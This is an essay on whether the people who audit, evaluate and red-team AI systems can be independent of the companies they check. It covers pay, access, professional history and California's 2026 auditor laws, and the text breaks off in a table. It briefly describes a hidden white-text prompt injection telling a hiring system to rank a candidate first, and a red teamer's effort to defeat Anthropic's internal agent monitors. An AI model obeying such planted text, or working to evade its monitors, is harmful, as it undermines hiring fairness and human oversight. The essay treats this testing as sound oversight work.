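# AI Oversight as a Profession, and Whether Its Members Can Be Independent

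## Who checks AI systems, and who employs them

AI oversight is the work of checking artificial intelligence systems, and the companies that build and use them, for faults, dangers and broken promises. A growing number of people do this for a living. Some work inside a company and make sure its engineers follow the rules. Others test a new model before its release, attack a product to find out how it fails, or examine it against a standard. Everyone else relies on their conclusions. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually cannot inspect the model behind it, because the developer keeps the details confidential and the hospital lacks the training to understand them.

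Checkers matter most when they find something bad, for instance that a model is good at planning cyberattacks or that a hiring tool marks women down. They have to report it to the company responsible, which often pays their salary or fee and nearly always controls the access they need for the next test. So a society that relies on expert checkers needs them to be willing to displease the companies they depend on. Whether they can do that is partly determined by who employs them and on what terms, and the terms vary a lot between kinds of checker.

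### Five kinds of checker

An in-house governance officer works for the company whose systems need checking. A typical task is the impact assessment. When a product team wants to switch on a new AI feature, the officer asks what data it uses, whom it could harm and what controls it needs. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which the privacy professionals' association IAPP produced with the governance software company Credo AI, says that many companies add questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. At IBM, one of the report's case studies, a core team of project managers, lawyers and technical specialists runs the process, and compliance specialists in the business units help manage the assessments.

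A red teamer deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Companies also employ their own red teamers, and specialist organisations such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well a model's safeguards resist attack.

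Commercial algorithmic auditors sell audits to clients. The British Standards Institution offers a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets and reports whether the system performs as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes how the service measures bias using an international technical standard, so that a second auditor could repeat the work.

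Frontier-model evaluators study the most capable general-purpose models. This is METR's main work. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026, and a month earlier it published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research. Evaluators usually get early access to a model, have it attempt a set of long tasks, and write up the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, puts the usual access period at no more than a few weeks and often only days.

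Governments employ testers to do similar work. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called CAISI. CAISSI's staff test for abilities that bear on national security, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

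### Audit, evaluation, red teaming and assurance

People in the field use these four words loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company sells a system that reads job applications and shortlists candidates, and advertises that, among equally qualified applicants, the shares of men and women shortlisted differ by no more than three percentage points.

An *evaluation* measures something, such as whether a hiring system shortlists men and women at different rates. For example, a tester might write 1,000 job applications, make two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and run them all through the system. If it shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the rates are 30% and 24%, a gap of six percentage points. The tester can report that gap without deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

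*Red teaming* means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. Here the tester hides white text on a white page, telling the system to rank this candidate first. If the trick works once, the weakness is real, though one success doesn't show how many applicants would try it. If it fails, a cleverer trick might still work, so red teaming can't rule out worse weaknesses than those it finds.

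An *audit* often includes an evaluation, but it also follows a procedure and ends in a conclusion about whether a standard is met or a claim is true. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the hiring system would first have to check whether the test applications resembled real ones and whether the company had supplied the same version that its customers run. The auditor would then compare the six-point gap with the advertised three and report that the company's claim is false.

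*Assurance* is the widest term. The UK government uses it for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, including a company's checks on itself. It would cover everything above, as well as a report that a seller uses to reassure a customer.

Published work often falls short of the stricter sense of "audit". In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together. They compared these documents with practice in aerospace, where such an audit needs an independent external auditor, a traceable process under a set standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur. They found large gaps in the AI literature, and almost two-thirds of the documents proposed an auditing method instead of applying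 an existing one. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous outside checks based on deep access to non-public information, and they wrote at the start of 2026 that it did not yet exist.

A second set of terms describes the checker's relationship to the company being examined (the auditee). In a first-party check, the company examines its own system. In a second-party check, someone with a stake in the deal examines it, usually a customer. For example, a bank might test the hiring system before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is an outsider who is neither seller nor buyer. Some researchers instead call a contractor hired by the developer a second party and reserve "third party" for people with no contract at all. Under the more common usage, a firm that the auditee has picked, briefed and paid still counts as a third party, so readers can infer very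 little about independence from the term alone.

### How the jobs arose

The imaginary test with paired names descends from the "audit studies" of discrimination that social scientists have run since the 1950s. In the best known, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on algorithms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did much better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Academics like these had no client to lose, but without privileged access they could test only what the products let an outsider see.

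Companies meanwhile set up their own ethics boards and "responsible AI" teams, often alongside an existing privacy office. IBM gave the work to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Professional services firms with roots in financial auditing also began to sell AI audits.

Frontier evaluation came last and grew out of a different worry, about what very capable models might do or help people do. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* dates the organisation's first independent safety evaluations to informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022. Britain and the United States announced government institutes in late 2023, and an international network of such institutes followed in 2024. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.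 Since then California has passed a law under which the state will designate expert auditors, and a few outside evaluators have started working inside AI companies with access like that of staff.

### How many there are, and what they earn

The size of the field depends on which of these people one counts. For frontier assessment, the best figure is in an appendix by Brundage and colleagues, who estimate "only a few hundred full-time employees" across specialised non-profits and government institutes. They used public information showing roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute, whose budget is £66 million a year. The American centre had substantially fewer resources. The estimate excludes conventional security auditors and the AI companies' own safety teams.

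That figure is from January 2026 and has probably risen. According to the conference profile *AI Engineer: AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, and planned to spend the money on a larger team and more research. Even if the occupation doubled in size, its members would fit in one or two lecture theatres, and they are supposed to keep watch on some of the world's richest companies.

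Commercial assurance looks far bigger. The UK government counted 524 firms in the British market, with an estimated 12,500 jobs. Only 84 of them specialise in AI assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 analysis, according to *What is AI assurance* by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. The government also says that third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. The jobs figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people check somebody else's AI. A newer count covers firms, but not jobs, in the related field of AI security. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* gives 66 providers in a 2025 study and 111 in its 2026 successor.

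Governance staff are the hardest to count because so many do the work alongside another job. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs from the summer of 2025. Of these, 51% mentioned AI, but only 68 (6%) had "AI" in the job title. Employers were mostly adding AI to a privacy post, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Because the researchers searched for privacy titles, they could not tell whether a separate occupation was forming elsewhere in the labour market. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, based on a spring 2024 survey of 671 respondents, also suggests that organisations mostly give the work to existing departments. Privacy and legal and compliance departments each led AI governance in 22% of organisations, and IT led it in 17%. Very few had a stand-alone department. Only ten respondents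 expected to need no more staff within a year.

The usual source on pay is the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), a survey that drew over 1,600 responses from more than 60 countries. People in legal and compliance roles in AI governance had an average base salary of $190,000. The IAPP sells certificates in this field, and at least 77% of its respondents held one, so the sample consists largely of its own customers. It also advertises that holders of its AI governance certificate, the AIGP, earn 26% more than people with no certificate. Geography alone could produce such a gap, since by the IAPP's own figures the median respondent in North America earned $190,000 and the median European $112,000. Pay in the job advertisements for privacy work in general was lower, with a median of $135,425 among those that disclosed it. Yener and colleagues think even that figure may be too high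 for the whole workforce.

Frontier evaluators can earn much more. METR advertised a job running evaluations in Berkeley at between $286,000 and $503,000. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that evaluators have to follow increasingly intricate safety arguments, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at the AI companies and has to compete with those companies to hire them. The companies being evaluated therefore set the going rate for evaluators' salaries, even when they don't pay those salaries themselves.

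### Who pays, who grants access, who can dismiss

Money is the most visible tie between checkers and AI companies, and some checkers avoid it. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does accept model access and large amounts of free use from those companies. Other checkers are usually funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess, according to Brundage and colleagues.

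Access to AI systems and developers' records is harder to do without. Anyone can test a public product to some extent, but researchers who probe too hard risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. The developer decides who can examine unreleased models and internal records, usually under a private contract whose terms the public never sees. Commercial auditors face the same obstacle on a smaller scale. The UK government lists lack of information as one of four main barriers in its market, and notes that firms may withhold what an auditor needs because of commercial secrecy.

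Evaluators' independence also depends on whether they control the resources needed to run their tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute devised new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. Across the African projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. This pattern does not require anyone to act in bad faith. The sample is small, however, and the researchers coded it from documents.

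Taxpayers fund government testers, but the American centre shows two limits to their independence. First, it gets its access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, and NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and expects it to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Second, its staff answer to politicians. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to put three of the centre's senior officials under two White House officials. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the centre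 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of worker. Its last column covers both dismissal and the quieter equivalent, in which a company does not invite the checker back.

| Worker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can dismiss, or end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house governance officer | The company under examination | Managers and product teams in the same company | The company |
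| Red teamer | The company, as employer or client; sometimes a non-profit or a government | The company, except for attacks on public products | The company, as employer or client; for outsiders, it can also close their accounts |
| Commercial algorithmic auditor | Usually the auditee | The auditee | The auditee, by hiring another firm next time |
| Frontier-model evaluator | At METR, donors and, for a small part, the European AI Office; elsewhere often donors and AI companies together | The developer, usually by private contract | The evaluator's own organisation; the developer can refuse access to the next model |
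| Government tester | Taxpayers | The developer, by voluntary agreement in the United States | Ministers and senior officials; the developer can leave a voluntary agreement |

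## What makes an occupation a profession, and how three earlier ones did it

Doctors, lawyers and accountants also live on fees from the people they advise or examine. Societies have usually let such workers form professions, with their own training, entry rules and codes of conduct, and some writers want the same for AI. In *AI Auditing*, for example, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw lessons from financial auditing and call for compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. But professions also bring their members status and a good income, and an occupation could gain both without its members becoming more willing to displease a client.

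### Wilensky's steps

The sociologist Harold Wilensky gave the best-known account of how an occupation becomes a profession. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) he examined the history of eighteen American occupations, ranging from medicine and law to city planning and funeral direction, and noted when each got its first training school, association, licensing law and so on. The established professions had mostly followed a typical order:

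1. People begin to do the work full time.
2. They set up a training school, which joins a university within a few decades if it didn't start in one.
3. Teachers and activists form associations, local ones before national ones.
4. The association campaigns for legal protection, usually a licence.
5. It adopts a formal code of ethics.

Some occupations skipped or swapped steps, and Wilensky put this down to power struggles of a kind found in every line of work.

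He thought completing the list mattered less than following the traditional model behind it, in which practitioners have expertise that lets them work without supervision and a "service ideal" that puts the people they serve ahead of their own gain. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he wrote that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of medicine or law. He had also found that bureaucracy weakened the service ideal more than it threatened autonomy. By that logic, an AI company's safety tester might be free to choose methods and still come to care mostly about the launch date. Outside practitioners had a different problem, because the more they looked to their clients for approval, the less control their colleagues had over them.

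Wilensky argued that an occupation has the best claim to exclusive control of its work when its knowledge is neither so vague that lay people already have it nor so narrow that someone could easily program it. Some of the knowledge used in AI checking is too vague, such as advice to "consider fairness", which is close to common sense, and some is too narrow, such as a fixed set of test questions that a script can run without an expert. Judging whether the resulting score supports a company's safety claim falls between these extremes and takes practice to learn.

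None of the five steps changes who pays the practitioner. An occupation could complete all five while its members still needed the goodwill of the companies they examined.

### Two views of the professional monopoly

Magali Sarfatti Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that professions are projects to create and control a market. In her account, expert advice is hard to sell because buyers can't tell good advice from bad, and anyone can offer it cheaply. Would-be professionals can't standardise advice as a manufacturer standardises a product, because a doctor's judgement can't be separated from the doctor. So they standardise the sellers, who must all take the same kind of course and pass the same examination. They then persuade the state to keep everybody else out, and the resulting scarcity raises their income and social standing. Larson argues that the language of public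 service helps to justify this monopoly, even when individual members sincerely mean it.

Eliot Freidson viewed the same arrangement more favourably. In *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), he compared three ways of organising work. Consumers control work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work under professionalism. His model of professionalism is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare real cases with. It requires an exclusive field of work, credentials and training that the occupation controls, and a commitment to doing good work ahead of making money.

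For Freidson, the monopoly has a purpose beyond income, because some shelter from competition makes it easier for professionals to refuse improper demands. A doctor with no cheap, untrained rivals, for example, can more easily turn away a patient who demands a harmful drug. When professions came under attack in his own day, Freidson worried less about their privileges than about their members' "ethical independence", which includes the freedom to resist using specialised knowledge purely for profit and efficiency.

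### Abbott on rivals for the same work

Wilensky traced the history of each occupation separately. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that this leaves out competition with other occupations, the main influence on an occupation's fate. He called an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work its "jurisdiction". When one group gains a jurisdiction, another usually has to give it up or share it.

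Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis means classifying the problem. In the previous section's imaginary hiring system, the gap between men and women was wider than the seller advertised. A statistician might see this as a measurement that needs repeating, a lawyer as possible discrimination, and an accountant as a false statement by management. Treatment is what the expert then does or recommends, such as a larger test, a change to the system or a corrected advertisement. Inference is the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment when the connection isn't obvious.

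An occupation that needs very little inference is easy to replace, because managers can write the reasoning down and give the work to cheaper staff. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book, gives library cataloguing as an example. Cataloguing was once a specialist skill, but librarians codified it and it became clerical work within their profession. Too much inference is also a weakness, because outsiders start to doubt that the experts have a method.

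In Abbott's view, professions differ from other occupations in that they use abstract knowledge to take over new areas. Accountants, for example, can describe their expertise as checking management's claims against evidence, which would include claims about a company's carbon emissions or AI systems as well as its accounts.

Occupations make these claims in law, public opinion and the workplace, and the results can differ a lot between the three. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an earlier article on lawyers and their competitors, Abbott mentions the treaties that American lawyers made with rival occupations, including one with accountants in 1944. Lawyers regarded these treaties as great achievements, but Abbott paid them little attention because practitioners in the other occupations ignored the state-level agreements and the national ones had little to do with what happened at work.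 A law on AI audits could likewise have little effect on the work if it named one occupation as the auditor while company engineers went on doing the real checking.

Rivals rarely win outright, so most contests end in some kind of compromise. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, applied Abbott's categories to a long contest between nurses and doctors. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, give further examples. The possible outcomes are:

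- Full jurisdiction, in which one occupation controls the work. Very occasionally two hold it equally, as when the law lets nurses diagnose and prescribe independently alongside doctors.
- Subordination, in which one occupation works under another's direction, as nurses traditionally have under doctors.
- Division of labour, in which each takes a part of the job. Architects and engineers share the building of houses in this way.
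- Intellectual jurisdiction, in which one group controls the knowledge and lets others practise. In some hospitals a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes a protocol, and a nurse supplies medicines strictly within it.
- Advisory jurisdiction, in which one occupation interprets or modifies what another does. The clergy may speak about the meaning of an illness that doctors have defined and treated.
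- Client differentiation, in which different groups do similar work for different clients. Large accounting firms might audit the AI systems of banks, for instance, while small specialist firms audit those of start-ups.

The rights nurses gained depended on more than their knowledge. Kroezen and colleagues found that doctors kept most of the control in most countries, and that nurses appeared to win wider rights where the aim of change was greater efficiency. A government that mainly wants AI audits to be quick and cheap may likewise open them to several occupations.

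Unsettled jurisdiction would matter for independence because clients can exploit it. If an accounting firm refuses to approve an AI system, the company can take the same job to a security consultancy with a different idea of what an audit is.

### From professional status to independence

People who want AI auditing to become a profession rarely spell out why its members would then be independent. Freidson's work supplies most of the premises they need:

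1. Outsiders can't judge expert work well, so fellow experts have to do it.
2. In a profession, fellow experts decide who may practise, and can expel a member who bends a judgement to suit a client.
3. A client who wants a more favourable opinion can't get it from someone outside the profession.
4. Training and colleagues teach members to value the purpose of the work above any one client's wishes. For an auditor, that purpose is a true report.
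5. So a member under pressure from a client has both a reason to refuse and some protection in refusing.

Larson's account casts doubt on whether fellow experts will use their powers this way. An association that disciplines its members also collects their subscriptions and speaks for them to the government. If it expelled many of them, the public would conclude that the profession's work is unreliable, which would hurt every member's business. Professional training may not favour the public either, because the profession has a large say in what its schools teach and may choose to teach good service to clients.

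Even if Larson is too cynical about motives, the argument has a gap. A licence keeps outsiders away, but it doesn't stop members from competing. If only licensed accountants may audit, a company that dislikes one accountant's opinion can hire another. The monopoly then protects the income of the profession as a whole but leaves each member nearly as exposed to pressure from clients as before. It would protect individual accountants only if the company expected all the others to give the same opinion, because they shared the same standards or feared the same punishment.

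Freidson could reply that the alternatives are worse. Without professional control, either the customer or the manager decides what counts as good work. A third-party auditor's customer is normally the auditee, and an in-house governance officer's manager works for the auditee. Professional standards at least come from outside the auditee. Three older occupations offer some evidence on whether such standards are strong enough to matter.

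### Accountants

Company law created much of the demand for auditors before accountants had secured the work. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to have auditors, but an auditor could be an ordinary shareholder with no training. Accountants in Edinburgh received a royal charter in 1854, when bankruptcies provided much of their business. Parliament dropped the general audit requirement in 1856 and brought it back in 1900. By then companies often chose professional accountants anyway, which in Abbott's terms gave accountants control of the work in the workplace. They gained legal control only in 1948, when Parliament reserved most company audits for members of recognised accounting bodies.

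The United States followed a different order. New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, and other states copied it. After the stock market crash, senators considered having government auditors certify the accounts of companies selling securities to the public. Colonel Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of accountants, opposed this at a hearing. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, Carter answered, "Our conscience." The profession made its major gain when the Securities Act of 1933 required these companies to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant.

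Congress had written "independent" into the law, but the company under audit still chose and paid its auditor. For decades the profession restrained competition between its members. In the 1970s, under pressure from antitrust authorities, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants dropped its bans on competitive bidding and advertising. Companies began to shop around for audits, and the big accounting firms looked for growth in consulting. By the end of the 1990s, consulting brought those firms more revenue than auditing did.

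Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, since its accounts worried some of them. One partner wrote in an email about the discussion that fees might reach $100 million a year. The firm kept the client. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's managers complained, and in March Andersen took him off Enron work.

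Enron went bankrupt that December. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

By Wilensky's criteria, auditing was a mature profession, with university training, examinations, licences and a code that required independence. The rival firm Deloitte had just examined Andersen's audit practice under the profession's peer review scheme, and Andersen had passed.

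Even without the consulting income, an audit fee of $25 million a year would have given Andersen a strong reason to please Enron. The treatment of Bass is more informative than that income. He applied professional standards against an important client's wishes, as Freidson would hope, and his firm then sidelined him. His professional training seems to have produced an independent judgement, but the firm's dependence on its client kept that judgement from having much effect. In 2002 Congress set up a regulator for auditors of public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and self-regulation of that work largely ended.

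### Engineers

Wyoming passed the first American law on engineering licences in 1907, after its state engineer complained about the poor maps that untrained people were submitting with applications for water rights. Every state had such a law by about 1950. A candidate typically must earn an accredited degree, gain around four years of experience and pass two examinations. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

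A licensed engineer can lose the right to practise, which gives the code some force. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. The risk of losing a licence gives an engineer a personal reason to resist a client who wants to cut corners.

However, most American engineers have no licence to lose. Most states have an "industrial exemption" that lets engineers employed by a manufacturer work on its products without one. A common estimate is that about one engineer in five has a licence. Licensed engineers tend to be consultants and people who design buildings, roads or water systems, while engineers who design cars and aircraft usually don't need a licence.

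Employers had wanted the exemption, and they had influence inside the profession. Edwin Layton's *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) describes how reformers in the early twentieth century tried to put engineers' duty to the public ahead of their duty to employers. The reformers met resistance in engineering societies where many leading members were business executives. Under the exemption, engineers need no licence where they rely on one company for salary, promotion and access to the work. The same gap could easily open in AI if the law licensed outside auditors but exempted developers' safety staff.

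In September 2018, a Massachusetts utility was replacing old gas pipes north of Boston under a plan that did not account for the lines that sensed the pressure in those pipes. Gas flowed into homes at far too high a pressure, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. State law exempted utilities from the usual rule that a licensed engineer must approve such plans. The National Transportation Safety Board urged Massachusetts to end the exemption, and the state did so within months.

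A licensed reviewer might well have spotted the mistake. But the planners had overlooked something, and there is no sign that a worried engineer tried to speak up and then gave in to the employer. The case is therefore good evidence for testing competence but little evidence about independence. A licence adds a penalty for giving in to pressure, but the employer can still punish an engineer who refuses.

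Engineers can also be well paid without being independent. Unlicensed engineers in industry often earn very good salaries and are well respected, but no outside body supports them when they disagree with a manager.

### Privacy officers

The privacy profession is the youngest of the three and the closest to AI governance, which has recruited many privacy staff. Most of its members work inside the organisations they check. West Germany required many companies to appoint a data protection official from 1977. In the United States, health privacy rules required hospitals and insurers to name a privacy official by 2003. The association now known as the IAPP was founded in 2000 and began offering certificates a few years later. In 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made data protection officers compulsory in many organisations and gave them some protection against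 dismissal.

Law created the posts, and an association trained and certified people to fill them. The occupation became large and well paid without a licence or a standard university degree. This departs considerably from Wilensky's order, and AI governance seems to be developing the same way.

Researchers disagree about what the officers achieved. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which covers five countries. In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers who helped shape company strategy and tried to build privacy into products from the start. Officers in France and Spain spent more time on formal compliance. The American result surprised many people because the country had no general privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to the Federal Trade Commission, whose broad and somewhat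 unpredictable powers gave executives a reason to listen to privacy officers, and to laws that forced companies to announce data breaches.

For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Ezra Waldman looked lower down in the organisation, interviewing engineers and designers as well as lawyers and privacy staff. He found that the broad ideas of chief privacy officers had mostly failed to reach the people building products. Engineers tended to think of privacy as encryption, or as a notice for users to read. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argued that technology companies shape how their privacy staff understand the job, so that sincere and hard-working people end up producing paperwork that lets data collection continue.

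These findings conflict less than they seem. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people known as leaders, who are likely to be unusually influential and to describe their own work favourably. The engineers in Waldman's study could see whether that influence affected their own work. A chief privacy officer can influence the board while a product team hardly knows what the officer wants.

Professional standing may not help much with that second problem. *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work* is about safety officers in scientific laboratories, who also have to get other experts to follow rules. The officers gained authority over the scientists by continuing to do routine chores they could have delegated, and the study casts doubt on how much authority comes from expertise or professional identity. A governance officer who only signs off on forms may therefore have less influence than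 one who regularly sits with the engineers.

Influence is also different from independence. Executives may listen to a privacy officer because the officer is good at finding ways to launch products without trouble. A harder test is whether the officer can stop a launch the company badly wants. Interviews about strategy and working habits don't show how often officers succeed at that. The American evidence does suggest that their bargaining power came largely from outside the company, through regulators and the fear of bad publicity. A certificate would add little to that power unless someone outside the company enforced the standards behind it.

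### Where AI's checkers stand on Wilensky's steps

AI's checkers have reached different points, and none of them has got very far.

| Step | Auditors and outside evaluators | Governance officers | Red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, though the frontier specialists number only in the hundreds | Often one part of a privacy, legal or compliance job | Yes, at AI companies and specialist firms |
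| Training school | No standard degree; much of the learning happens at work | Short courses and certificates, including the IAPP's | No standard degree; many skills come from computer security |
| Association | Early efforts, such as the AI Evaluator Forum, founded by organisations | The IAPP, which began with privacy | No dominant body of their own |
| Legal protection | California will designate expert auditors, but there is no general licence | None | None |
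| Code of ethics | No code that binds the whole occupation | No code that binds the whole occupation | No code that binds the whole occupation |

The law has begun to require AI audits before there is agreement on how to do them. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers using certain automated hiring tools must get a bias audit from an independent auditor, but the rule doesn't require the auditor to hold any qualification. British company auditors were in a similar position in 1844. Farley and Lansang note that AI audits lack universally accepted standards, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for work between developers and outside assessors as "nascent". Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and a separate body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Both were still proposals at the start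 of 2026.

Meanwhile, other organisations are deciding what counts as an AI audit. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Organisations are starting to negotiate an auditor's independence with one another, along with the methods used and the data the auditor may see, and an auditor who needs the contract is poorly placed to insist on better terms.

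The history of research metrics suggests what can happen if AI evaluators don't agree on methods of their own. Universities and funders wanted simple measures of research quality, and academics produced many. Jappe and colleagues counted 169 instances of new citation metrics since 1972. But anyone could enter the field, and it never formed a community of specialists with the authority to say which measures were sound. Instead, the metrics that citation database companies chose to distribute became the working standard. AI developers could set the standard for safety tests in the same way, since they have the models, the computing power and plenty of people able to design them, and outside evaluators would then be judging the developers by the developers' own tests.

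## The contest over who may audit AI

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI in California. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to join a register. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate some auditors as experts in AI risk. Accountants, software companies, campaign groups and Anthropic all took positions on AB 1405, and legislators rewrote both bills heavily before the final votes.

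This was a contest for jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. The result matters for independence because the occupation that gains the work brings its own rules about clients and any body that enforces them.

### A register without an examination

California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

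The definition probably excludes much of what frontier evaluators now do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Someone hired to check that a developer follows its framework would probably have to register, but someone who measures how well the developer's newest model writes malware probably wouldn't, because they are testing the model's abilities, not the company's compliance.

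To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies a business name, contact details, a list of the state laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, with references to the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about accuracy. It may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes the information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require applicants to pass an examination, hold a degree or show any experience.

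The law does require a registered firm to staff each audit with people who collectively have the necessary skills, but the firm judges that for itself, and the agency can investigate only after somebody reports misconduct. It is not obvious who would report a lenient audit. The auditor must give its report to the auditee, but the law requires neither of them to publish it. The auditee has little reason to complain about a favourable report, which leaves mainly the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they speak up.

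Another provision could help auditors when a company withholds information. Each report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An auditor who never saw the training records would have to say so, and a customer or regulator who later obtained the report could see it.

No California law required an independent third-party audit of AI when legislators took their final vote, according to an official analysis that CalMatters reproduces. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that several bills had contained such a requirement at some stage. An earlier version of the frontier transparency act would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A law on companion chatbots also lost its audit requirement before it passed. California has therefore regulated AI auditors without first requiring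 companies to hire them.

The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards. It based this partly on a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The signatories wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct, and they described the supply of AI auditors as virtually non-existent. In the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), opponents argue that the state should encourage voluntary assessments first. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to another Senate committee, also opposed the bill.

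Their worry about quality is reasonable, since audits without agreed methods could be expensive and contradict one another. But it is a weaker argument for waiting, because a credentialed profession is unlikely to form before there is paid work for it. In Britain, the audit requirement came before the trained auditors. Anthropic, which could itself be audited, supported the bill as a simple step towards a supply of qualified auditors.

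### The ban that disappeared

Suppose a registered firm wants to audit the imaginary hiring system from the first section. Under AB 1405, it couldn't take the work if it had helped to build the system. It couldn't assign anyone who had worked for the seller in the previous 12 months in a job that materially involved the system. Nobody could seek or discuss a job with the seller while taking part in the audit. The firm would also have to turn the work down if it had any other interest or relationship likely to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest, so the seller may still choose and pay the firm.

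Legislators changed these rules substantially in August 2026. The table compares the version of July 2025 with the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the auditee afterwards | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Allowed; the ban on job talks lasts only while the person is taking part in the audit |
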